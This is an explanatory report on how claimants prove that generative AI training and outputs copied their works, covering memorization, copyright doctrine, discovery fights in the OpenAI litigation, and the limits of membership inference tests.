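# Proving causation in copyright and likeness lawsuits over generative AI outputs

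## What does a claimant have to prove?

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or speech on request. Companies build them from very large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright, and many copyright owners have sued. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) puts the number of pending copyright suits over generative AI at more than one hundred. Most challenge the use of works in training, and a growing number concern outputs that match or resemble a work. Performers and others have also brought claims over synthetic versions of their voices and faces. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on November 5 that US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

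However the courts rule on that, a claimant still has to prove cause and effect, for example that a particular song was used to train a model and that the model produced a particular output as a result. Ordinary copying cases raise the same problem, but generative models make it harder because of the way they store what they learn.

### How a model is trained, and what it keeps

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how generative models work. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. Developers then run examples (the training data) through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece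 of one. Given "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a well-trained model should assign a high probability to "foolishness". Models for pictures and sound work similarly and need a great deal of material. The music company Rightsify told the Copyright Office that a commercially viable music model requires at least a million songs.

To generate text, software repeatedly uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token and adds it to the text. The choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "Harry" may be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

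Nothing in this process links an output to its sources. A training item leaves small changes spread across the model's weights, mixed with the changes left by everything else, whereas an ordinary computer file occupies identifiable 1s and 0s. Lemley and Cooper stress that the people who build models typically don't know what a model has retained or where, so the companies are not hiding the answer. A court can order a company to hand over its datasets, but not a list of the works behind a given chorus, because no such list exists.

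A model's weights mostly hold general patterns, but sometimes they hold a specific item, which researchers call memorization. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines the term for lawyers: a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction means deliberately prompting a model to output such a copy. Regurgitation means that a model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended.

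A model's next-word probabilities can show that it has memorized a text. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it then gave each correct next word more than 90%. Starting from "Colorless", it would therefore produce the whole sentence about one time in seven or better (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). General knowledge of English would not produce that result, since the sentence is famous for making no sense.

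How much models memorize is in dispute. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described memorization as a rare bug. Lemley and Cooper reject any general rate of memorization because the published figures depend on the model, the data and the extraction method. Duplicates in the training data and repeated training on the same item make memorization more likely.

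A system can also reproduce a work that its model never memorized. Chatbots and similar products often use retrieval, in which the system searches for material related to a user's question and gives the model the text of the top results along with the question. The output can then repeat an article published that morning, which was not in any training dataset. Copies made through retrieval may also infringe, but they are not evidence that the model was trained on the work. Products also contain filters that block some outputs, so a chatbot's failure to reproduce a work does not show that the underlying model hasn't memorized it.

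### Four links

A claimant who wants to trace a loss all the way back to training has four things to establish:

- the training link: the work was in the training data;
- the retention link: the model kept something of it;
- the output link: the output derives from the work;
- the loss link: the output, or the copying itself, caused the claimant a loss.

Proving one step in the causal chain does not prove the next. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of Meta's Llama, but it yielded no near-verbatim text under the method Lemley and Cooper used to extract nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a Llama model. A filter may stop a memorized work from reaching users, and an output may copy a work without reducing its owner's sales.

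An output that is close enough to a training item can also support the earlier links in the chain, training and retention. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that if a model reproduces a training item, and neither the prompt nor any other input supplied the expression, that expression must exist in some form in the weights. Much of the litigation is about how close the output must be and whether the claimant has ruled out the other inputs.

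### What copyright law asks

US copyright law does not use this four-part scheme. *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires a plaintiff to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original expression. The second element has two parts. In vLex's copy of the jury instructions from *Moonbug Entm't Ltd. v. Babybus (Fujian) Network Tech. Co., Ltd*, a dispute over the children's series *CoComelon*, the judge separated "factual copying", meaning the plaintiff's work was the source of the defendant's, from "unlawful appropriation", meaning the defendant took elements that the law protects.

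The causal question in a copyright claim is whether the defendant in fact copied the work, known as factual copying. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright* allows both direct evidence, such as an admission, and indirect evidence. Plaintiffs using indirect evidence usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, that showing creates a presumption of copying. If the similarity is "striking", meaning that coincidence, independent creation or a shared source cannot explain it, the plaintiff does not have to prove access separately.

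The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving independent creation, since copyright does not prohibit creating the same thing independently. In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian* (1971), the defendants had access to the plaintiff's jeweled pin and made one that was obviously similar. They won because the trial court had substantial evidence that they had designed theirs independently. In *Granite Music*, in a passage quoted by the law firm Vondran Legal, the Ninth Circuit held that any evidence of how the defendant composed the song is relevant, including "his training" and his access to other works. The court was referring to a human songwriter's training. When the song comes from a generative model, the defendant holds almost all the evidence about training, so it matters a good deal who has to produce it.

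Courts test for unlawful appropriation by comparing the works themselves for substantial similarity. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test* combines an objective comparison of specific expressive elements with a subjective test of whether an ordinary audience would find the works substantially similar in their total concept and feel. Only protected expression counts, so courts disregard facts, ideas and stock musical devices. Any telling resemblance, however, can help prove copying in fact. A reproduced typing error, for example, is good evidence of copying even though copyright doesn't protect it.

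Strong proof of copying in fact does not reduce the similarity a claimant must prove. Courts in the Ninth Circuit once accepted less similarity when the plaintiff had strong proof of access, under the inverse ratio rule. The full Ninth Circuit abandoned that rule in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the case over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". A company's admission that it trained on a song is therefore strong evidence of copying in fact, but it does not help prove that an output is similar to the song.

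The plaintiff must also show that the defendant caused the infringement. The Ninth Circuit treats this as the ordinary causation required for other civil wrongs, and it does not hold a website responsible for merely giving users a place to upload and share. An AI company can make a similar argument when a user's prompt led to the output. Under the but-for test, which is common in civil cases, a court asks whether the result would have occurred without the alleged cause. In an AI case, a court can apply this test to the output (would these words have appeared if the song had been absent from the training data?) and to the money (would the songwriter have earned more if the output had never existed?), but the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other.

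A claimant does not have to prove loss to establish copyright infringement. Loss matters for fair use and for damages, although US law lets the owner of a work registered in time claim statutory damages without proving any loss.

### How sure the court has to be

The plaintiff has to prove these elements by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. English courts apply the same standard, called the balance of probabilities. Germany's standard is higher, requiring the judge to be personally convinced, with no reasonable doubt for practical purposes.

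The useful measure for technical evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a test flags 90% of the songs a model trained on and 15% of the songs it did not train on. The 15% is the false positive rate, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 15, or 6. If the other evidence puts the odds that a song was in the training data at 1 to 3, a positive result raises them to 6 to 3, a probability of 67%, and the plaintiff has met the standard. If the false positive rate were 45%, the ratio would be only 2 and the odds would rise to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, so the plaintiff would lose. Judges seldom do this arithmetic openly, but it explains why a test with no known false positive rate is hard to use, since nobody can say how much weight a court should give a positive result.

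### Fair use

A defendant who has copied can still win in the United States by showing fair use. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.23 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Fair Use*, the defendant must prove this, again by a preponderance of the evidence. The court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value.

A claimant does not formally have to prove market harm, but in practice she should have evidence of it. In 2025, two federal judges in California found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use, and the *Kadrey* judge emphasized how little evidence the authors had offered on the market for their books.

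### Claims over a voice or a face

A likeness claim protects a person's identity and does not depend on copyright ownership. The rules vary by state. Under California common law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent and to the defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise, and that she was injured as a result.

The main defense is free speech. Under Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2003), the defendant has to prove either that the work adds a new expression, meaning or message to the likeness, or that the work's value does not come primarily from the plaintiff's fame.

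None of those elements concerns training. A user can upload a photograph or a short recording to a general-purpose system and get back a convincing imitation of someone who is not in its training data. The dispute in such a case is over whether the output depicts the plaintiff and who made it. The plaintiff can win without evidence about training, though such evidence may help explain a resemblance.

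### Different claims need different links

A claimant who sues over copying for training has to prove that the defendant trained on the work, but doesn't have to point to any output. The clearest example is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross trained a legal search engine on memos derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions on its Westlaw service. One of the questions on appeal, as given in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, described the search engine as one "that produced only non-infringing outputs". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, still rejected Ross's fair use defense on September 29, 2026. It was the first such ruling by a US appeals court on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training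 Lawsuit* (2026). The precedent has limits, since Ross's product retrieved opinions and generated nothing. The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in the pending generative AI cases, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

Lemley and Cooper note that defendants in suits over generative models generally concede that their datasets contained copies, and argue that making them was fair use. The link between a claimant's work and the training data is seriously contested when it is unclear whether that work was among the millions of items in the dataset.

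A second kind of claim is that the model itself is an unlawful copy, which depends on whether the model retains the work. Courts have split on this question. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held the same month that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. US courts have rejected the broad theory that a model is automatically a derivative of everything in its training data, but have not yet decided whether a model that memorized a work contains a copy of it. The U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that it does, but only for the memorized works. The office's report was still a pre-publication version in mid-2026, and even a final version would not bind courts, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) points out. Lemley and Cooper expect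 US judges to find a copy only where it is straightforward to extract the work. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no such clients as of July 2026.

A copyright claim over an output requires a causal link between the claimant's work and the output, and substantial similarity between the two. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the court rejected the argument that every output of a model infringes the books in its training data. Whitford (2026) found in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test in weighing AI output* that judges still require copyright owners to plausibly allege that an output is substantially similar to their work.

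### The songwriter's chorus

In a hypothetical case, a songwriter named Dora Whelan released a folk song called "Tin Boats" in 2019. Its chorus has 32 words over eight bars. In 2026 a listener sends her a clip from a music generator, Songmill, whose chorus shares 28 of those words in the same order and follows her melody except for two notes. The listener claims to have asked only for a folk chorus about leaving a fishing town. Songmill can look up lyrics online and accepts audio uploads. Its maker won't disclose the training data. Whelan's lyrics appear on her own website and on a fan's lyrics page, and a stranger's cover of the song is on a video site.

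At least five explanations would fit some or all of what she has seen, besides the natural conclusion that Songmill trained on "Tin Boats" and memorized the chorus.

| Rival explanation | What would have happened | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Songmill combined common chords and stock phrases and landed near her chorus | The output link, and with it any inference back to retention and training |
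| Common source | Her chorus and the clip both follow an older ballad | The output link, and how much of the chorus is original to her |
| The user's prompt | The listener pasted in her lyrics or uploaded her recording | Retention and training, and who caused the copying |
| Retrieval | Songmill fetched a lyrics page while answering | Retention and training, but not the output link |
| A copy on another site | The maker collected the fan's page or the cover, and never her own files | Which copy was in the training data, but not whether the song was |

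Coincidence quickly becomes a less plausible explanation as a match gets longer. A match of twenty-eight consecutive words is hard to attribute to chance, but a run of six notes over familiar chords could easily be a coincidence. The number of attempts also matters, because a claimant who generates ten thousand clips and shows the court the closest one is more likely to have found a match by chance. Lemley and Cooper warn that a badly designed extraction test can make chance output look like memorized text.

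If a defendant argues that both works drew on a common source, the claimant's best answer is detail that only the claimant's version contains. Such detail was decisive in *Ross*, where the headnotes and training memos both went back to the same judicial opinions and some overlap was inevitable. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge saw "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying" in memos that looked more like the headnote than the opinion. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that he granted summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on headnotes whose wording differed from the opinion's but was closely tracked by the memos. Whelan would likewise compare the old ballad with her chorus and look for places where she departed from it and Songmill followed her.

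The explanation AI companies have pressed hardest is that the user's prompt produced the match. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the system. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that with precise enough instructions one could read the *Times* off a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a toothpick has no relationship to the newspaper, while a model that memorized an article produces it far more readily than other text. The toothpick works only because the instructions contain the whole article. The question is therefore how much of the reproduced expression was already in the prompt. If the listener typed only a request for a song about a fishing town, the 28 words came from somewhere else. But the clip is not evidence that Songmill trained on "Tin Boats" if the listener uploaded the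 song.

If Songmill retrieved the lyrics when it produced the output, Whelan's claim over training would fail, but she would still have a claim over the output because the lyrics came from her song. She can test for retrieval by having someone run the same prompt with the look-up feature off, or by asking for the record of what Songmill fetched.

The fan's copy of the lyrics on another site weakens Whelan's claim the least, because copying from a copy is still copying. If a dataset held the fan's page, it held her lyrics. The cover helps her less if she wants to claim for the 2019 recording as well as the song, because a cover contains none of that recording's sound. The fan's page also bears on loss, because a listener who could already read the words there for free had little reason to pay for them.

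## How do claimants show from records that a work was in the training data?

Whelan could most quickly learn whether Songmill trained on "Tin Boats" by looking in its training files. If she sued, she could ask for them in discovery, the stage before a US trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. She could also ask for download records and internal messages, require the company to admit or deny specific facts in writing, and have her lawyer question its staff under oath in a deposition.

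Finding Whelan's lyrics on the company's servers would help her a great deal, but it would not by itself prove that the model was trained on them. Developers filter what they collect, assemble it into datasets, and may use different datasets for different models. Whelan would also have to show that the downloaded lyrics went into a dataset and that this dataset was used to train the model that made the clip.

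When a training dataset is public, a claimant can start looking for a work in it without the defendant's help. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists over the image model Stable Diffusion, a plaintiff used the website haveibeentrained.com to identify works in the training data. A federal judge in California let the direct infringement claim proceed in 2023, without deciding it (Mukherjee and Chang, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, 2026). When the dataset is private, the evidence has to come from the defendant.

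### Downloads and admissions

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the evidence that hurt the company was about how it had obtained its books. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that downloading them from pirate sites to build a permanent library was a separate use and not a fair one. Someone who copies a book from a pirate site, he wrote, "has infringed already, full stop". On that reasoning, the download itself infringes, whatever the company later does with the file. The plaintiffs did not allege that any output copied their books, so Anthropic's documents and its own account of its downloads were enough, and nobody had to test the model.

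The authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York have built their case the same way. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which covers 194 books, relies on the *Bartz* passages about piracy. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI employees downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, in late 2018 and downloaded more after June 2019. The company made the books into two datasets called "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", and the plaintiffs say it renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" in its GPT-3 paper to hide their source. They say that versions of both datasets went into GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The court has not ruled on this argument, but the plaintiffs also state that the defendants do not dispute copying the books and rely on fair use.

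With an admission like that, claimants can show without any search that a work was used in training, but this does not decide the case, and judges may disagree about how much a download proves. The Class Plaintiffs acknowledge that the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* found that Meta downloaded books only to train its models, but they argue that OpenAI's case is different because OpenAI also used the books for other purposes. If the New York court disagrees, it could judge the downloading together with the training, and a finding of fair use could then excuse both.

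### Searching OpenAI's datasets

News publishers suing OpenAI in the same New York proceedings have had a harder time. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the main source of its training text as a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public index of billions of web pages. OpenAI acknowledges that some of those pages contained news articles, as did other datasets it built from websites. But it refers throughout to its "alleged" use of the articles in the lawsuit, and acknowledging that the datasets contain news articles does not concede that they contain any particular one.

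The publishers give their side in a July 2026 motion for sanctions, meaning penalties for misconduct in the case (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They are the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, the Intercept and Ziff Davis. In February 2024 the *Times* asked OpenAI for documents showing how much *Times* content was in the training datasets, and for a list of every item in them. The authors asked the court to make OpenAI admit or deny that it had trained on each of their books. OpenAI offered to let the claimants inspect the data.

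At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the claimants' lawyers and experts would work on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The court questioned why it would be more efficient for the claimants to run the searches, but ordered the sandbox.

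To find an article in a dataset of this size, a program breaks the article into short runs of words, called n-grams, and looks for documents that contain many of them. A looser "fuzzy" search also finds passages that differ by a few words. News articles are harder to match reliably because different papers print the same quotations and agency reports. A ten-word match may be a politician's remark that a hundred papers carried, but several matching paragraphs are hard to explain unless the dataset contains the article or a copy of it.

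The News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They told the court that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down running searches. On November 20, 2024, they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. They then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

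The parties now dispute whether any of this was necessary. The publishers argue that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their content for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from regurgitating copyrighted text. They rely mainly on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an engineer OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf, who was questioned for a second time in April 2026. The public version of the motion redacts most of his testimony, so outsiders cannot check how well those tools would have met the publishers' requests. OpenAI had told the court in February that Project Giraffe's analysis addressed a "different question", though a closely related one.

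OpenAI answered the motion in August, calling it an "end run around proving their case" and defending the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the publishers were mischaracterizing events and objecting to routine practices in a heavily litigated case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

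The court has ruled on Monaco's testimony, but the larger accusation appears undecided. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, found him badly prepared for his first deposition and ordered another three and a half hours of questioning. She postponed a decision on penalties and said she might recommend treating some of his answers as admissions, according to a news report that the copyright blogger Currier reposted. After the publishers filed their July motion, she told the parties to propose a schedule for further briefs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The motion also concerns logs of users' ChatGPT conversations, which are a separate kind of evidence.

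PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports OpenAI's account of what the searches found. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 *Times* articles published between 1928 and 2024. Their experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of the works in training. OpenAI argues that the publishers have no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million or so, about two in five.

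A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the article may never have been in the data or the search may have missed it. Its weight depends on how good the tools were and how much of the data they covered. The dispute over the sandbox therefore matters for proving that a work was in the training data, since the publishers have to prove copying work by work and OpenAI can use every gap in the search results against them. Judge Sidney Stein had not yet ruled on the summary judgment motions when Hendrix wrote *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) on November 11.

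### Comparing the texts in *Ross*

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the training data was small enough for a judge to read part of it himself. Ross had commissioned about 25,000 training memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they labeled "great" were most often those Westlaw linked to the headnote, which suggested that they had relied on Westlaw for the answers too.

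Ross's own expert stated that, in a batch of 2,830, the questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the judicial opinions, which made it hard to attribute the overlap to the shared opinions. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes how Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the question, headnote and opinion for each of the 2,830 rather than simply accepting the concession, and in February 2025 found copying of 2,243 headnotes.

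The judge counted a headnote only if no reasonable juror could doubt, from the comparison, that it was copied. That test is much stricter than the more-likely-than-not standard that would apply at trial, so the 2,243 headnotes he counted are a minimum. He did not find that Ross had created the other 587 questions in the batch independently, and he left disputes over thousands more headnotes for trial.

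The Third Circuit's decision of September 29, 2026 adds little on this point. The appeal was about whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) noted that, for purposes of the appeal, Ross did not challenge the finding that LegalEase and its subcontractor copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what they did. Her opinion explains in a footnote how the 2,830 became 2,243, but the court did not have to decide whether the method was sound, so a claimant who cites *Ross* for the method is relying on the trial judge.

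A three-way comparison like this would be harder to apply to a large scraped dataset, where nobody has paired each document with the work it may have come from. Scraped copies are often verbatim, which helps claimants, but the copies are difficult to find.

### Where the records run out

**Copies on other sites.** A claimant who searches only for her own web address will miss copies that other people have posted, such as the fan's page with Whelan's lyrics, so she has to search for the words themselves. For songs, a text search won't find a recording, and a search for her recording may not find a stranger's cover, so an inspection has to include each form in which the work circulates.

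Nobody disputes that OpenAI deleted the two LibGen datasets before it released ChatGPT in 2022 (Belanger, *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*, 2025). The Class Plaintiffs say that OpenAI deleted them in summer 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training dataset. Without the files, the plaintiffs have to rely on what OpenAI wrote about them. Their brief cites records OpenAI made during the deletion, but the public version redacts their contents.

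Internal messages can supply some of the missing evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about training, the deletion of the LibGen material and ways to get more books. She rejected the company's argument that most of the messages were confidential legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal.

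OpenAI has fought hardest over its messages with its lawyers about the deletion. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Stein said the messages might be privileged, which would let OpenAI keep them secret, but that "it's not a good look" for the company to have wavered in its position. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) adds that the messages could expose OpenAI to billions of dollars in damages if they show that it knowingly broke the law.

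They could also affect the proof of copying. Under the federal rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. But the party must have had a duty to preserve the evidence, which begins when it knows or should know that the evidence may be needed in a lawsuit. The Authors Guild did not sue until September 2023, more than a year after the date the authors give for the deletion. The authors would therefore have to show that OpenAI should have expected a lawsuit in 2022, and its lawyers' discussions at the time would be good evidence of that.

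**Models trained on other models' outputs.** The records can also be complete and still not contain the work. Suppose a model learns from a novel, and its developer has it generate millions of passages, removes any that obviously copy the novel, and trains a second model on the rest. The novel is not in the second model's training data, and a third model trained on the second's outputs is even further removed from it. Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering", because any resemblance between the last model's output and the novel will look like coincidence, and nobody who inspects that model's training data will find the novel there.

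One proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer. If a court has found that training a model infringed copyright, it would presume that any later model derived mainly from the first model's outputs is tainted too. The later model's developer could rebut this by proving that its training data had an independent and lawful origin, or that it had rebuilt the model to remove the problem. The rationale is that the developer has records of where its data came from and the claimant does not.

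The proposal's weakness is its breadth, since the developer of a tainted model could be liable even if nobody can point to an output that resembles the novel. If none of the novel's expression survives in the later model, it is hard to say what that model has copied. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge the concern that such a rule could discourage legitimate work built on earlier models. The rule would also seldom apply at present, because it requires a ruling that the first model's training was unlawful, and the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both ruled for the developers on training. More modestly, claimants could ask in discovery which models generated a developer's synthetic data, and then seek those models' training records.

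### Disclosure duties

All of this evidence comes from lawsuits, and a claimant usually needs some reason to suspect copying before she can bring one, which disclosure laws could give her. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, developers must name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but they do not have to list individual works. Whelan might learn from such a summary that Songmill's maker had scraped a popular lyrics site, but probably not that it had copied one fan's page.

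The TRAIN Act, a bill that US senators reintroduced in July 2025, would go further. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work get a subpoena from a court clerk without first suing for infringement. The developer would have to provide copies of the works it used, or records that identify them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

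## Can membership inference replace the records?

A claimant may lose her case because she cannot see the training records. In 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim over the Mosaic AI program. Morgante (2025), in *Discovery Block In Authors’ Direct Infringement Claim Against Mosaic AI Program*, asked how copyright owners can prove that a developer used their works when the details of its datasets are secret. Even a claimant who gets discovery may find that the files are gone, as with OpenAI's LibGen datasets.

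Membership inference might avoid both problems, because it tests the model and needs no records. Researchers call items in the training data members and all other items non-members. They usually call the tests "attacks" because they first studied them as a threat to the privacy of people whose data was used to train a model.

### Scoring a passage

To test whether a model trained on Whelan's chorus, an expert would first run the words through the model and note the probability it gave each token that actually came next. The usual score is the loss, the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of 10%, the loss would be 2.3, and at 50% it would be 0.69. Training lowers a model's loss on its training data, so a low loss suggests the model trained on the chorus.

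But a chorus full of stock phrases would have a low loss even if the model had not been trained on it, so the expert has to estimate what the loss would have been in that case. She calls the chorus a member of the training set if its actual loss is below that estimate by more than a threshold she sets. The variants of the test differ mainly in how they estimate that loss.

The simplest membership inference test applies one loss threshold to every passage. Some versions divide the loss by the compressed size of the text to correct for repetitive writing. Another variant, Min-K%, scores only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, often the bottom 20%, on the theory that an unseen passage will contain a few words with very low probability. All these tests need token probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model whose weights are public, but many commercial services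 return only text, so a claimant would have to ask the court to order access.

Stronger tests use reference models, which are similar models whose training data the expert knows. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known of these tests, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The expert trains many reference models on random samples of data, so that some have seen the passage and others have not. She uses the scores from the two groups to work out how many times more probable the target model's score would be if it had trained on the passage than if it had not. To do this she needs token probabilities from the target, knowledge of how its developer trained it, similar data, and the money to train dozens of models, which is prohibitively expensive when the target is a large commercial model.

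*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that a claimant can run with only a chatbot subscription. She gives the model the start of a document, asks it many times to continue, and measures how much of the real continuation appears in the answers as matching runs of words. She then combines the results, for example by taking the highest, and treats a score above a chosen threshold as evidence that the model was trained on the document. More attempts tend to improve accuracy. The method worked less well on GPT-4o than on older OpenAI models.

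The last variant, dataset inference, tests a collection of works together. Its standard form requires token probabilities and a similar collection that the developer certainly did not use.

### How much a positive result proves

Suppose a test flags 10% of works that were in the training data and 1% of works that were not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10. If the other evidence puts the probability that a work was in the training data at 50%, a positive result raises it to about 91%. If the other evidence puts that probability at only 10%, a positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%, which barely meets the civil standard.

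If the false positive rate is really 8%, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.25. A positive result then raises a starting probability of 50% only to about 56%, and one of 10% to 12%.

A negative result is very weak evidence in either case. The first test returns a negative for 90% of members and 99% of non-members, so a negative result lowers a 50% probability of membership only to about 48%. A developer could not use that result to show that it had left the work out of the training data.

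Many papers report a different figure, the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be fairly high even when the test can't identify any single member with confidence. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should report how many members a test identifies at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure. LiRA identified ten times as many members as they did, but on models much smaller than today's.

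Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran the most thorough trial of LiRA on language models, reported in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. When they showed a model each item once, as is usual, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For a small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the training data and showed the model each item twice. They also found no correlation between how easily a test detected an item and whether they could extract it, so a test might detect a work that a chatbot won't recite, or miss one that it will.

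*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the method's performance. When the models were well trained and members were realistically rare, its precision (the share of flagged items that really are members) fell far below the near-perfect level. The scores still ranked items usefully, so an investigator could use them to decide which works to look for first in a dataset.

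### The missing comparison group

Measuring the false positive rate of a membership inference test requires non-members, which are works known not to be in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no valid set of non-members exists for a commercial model, and that better tests won't change this.

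For Whelan, the relevant false positive rate is how often the test would still have flagged "Tin Boats" if Songmill's maker had trained the same model without it. Measuring this would require retraining Songmill without the song, preferably many times. Whelan doesn't have the training data or the training method, and even with both she couldn't afford the computing. Experts therefore substitute other works that they believe the model has not seen, and Zhang and colleagues discuss the ways of choosing them.

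The most common choice for comparison is material published after the developer stopped collecting data. However, newer articles mention newer events, which alone makes them harder for a model to predict. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple classifiers beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks without consulting the model, just by telling old text from new. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in one of the benchmarks they used, which compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Even with the date difference to help, n-gram coverage reached an AUC of only 0.64 on GPT-3.5.

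An expert can reduce the difference by comparing works from just before the cutoff date with works from just after it. But then she can test only works from that narrow period. The developer may have collected the relevant website a year earlier, and then none of those works are members. Cutoff dates are also unreliable, since some developers add later material.

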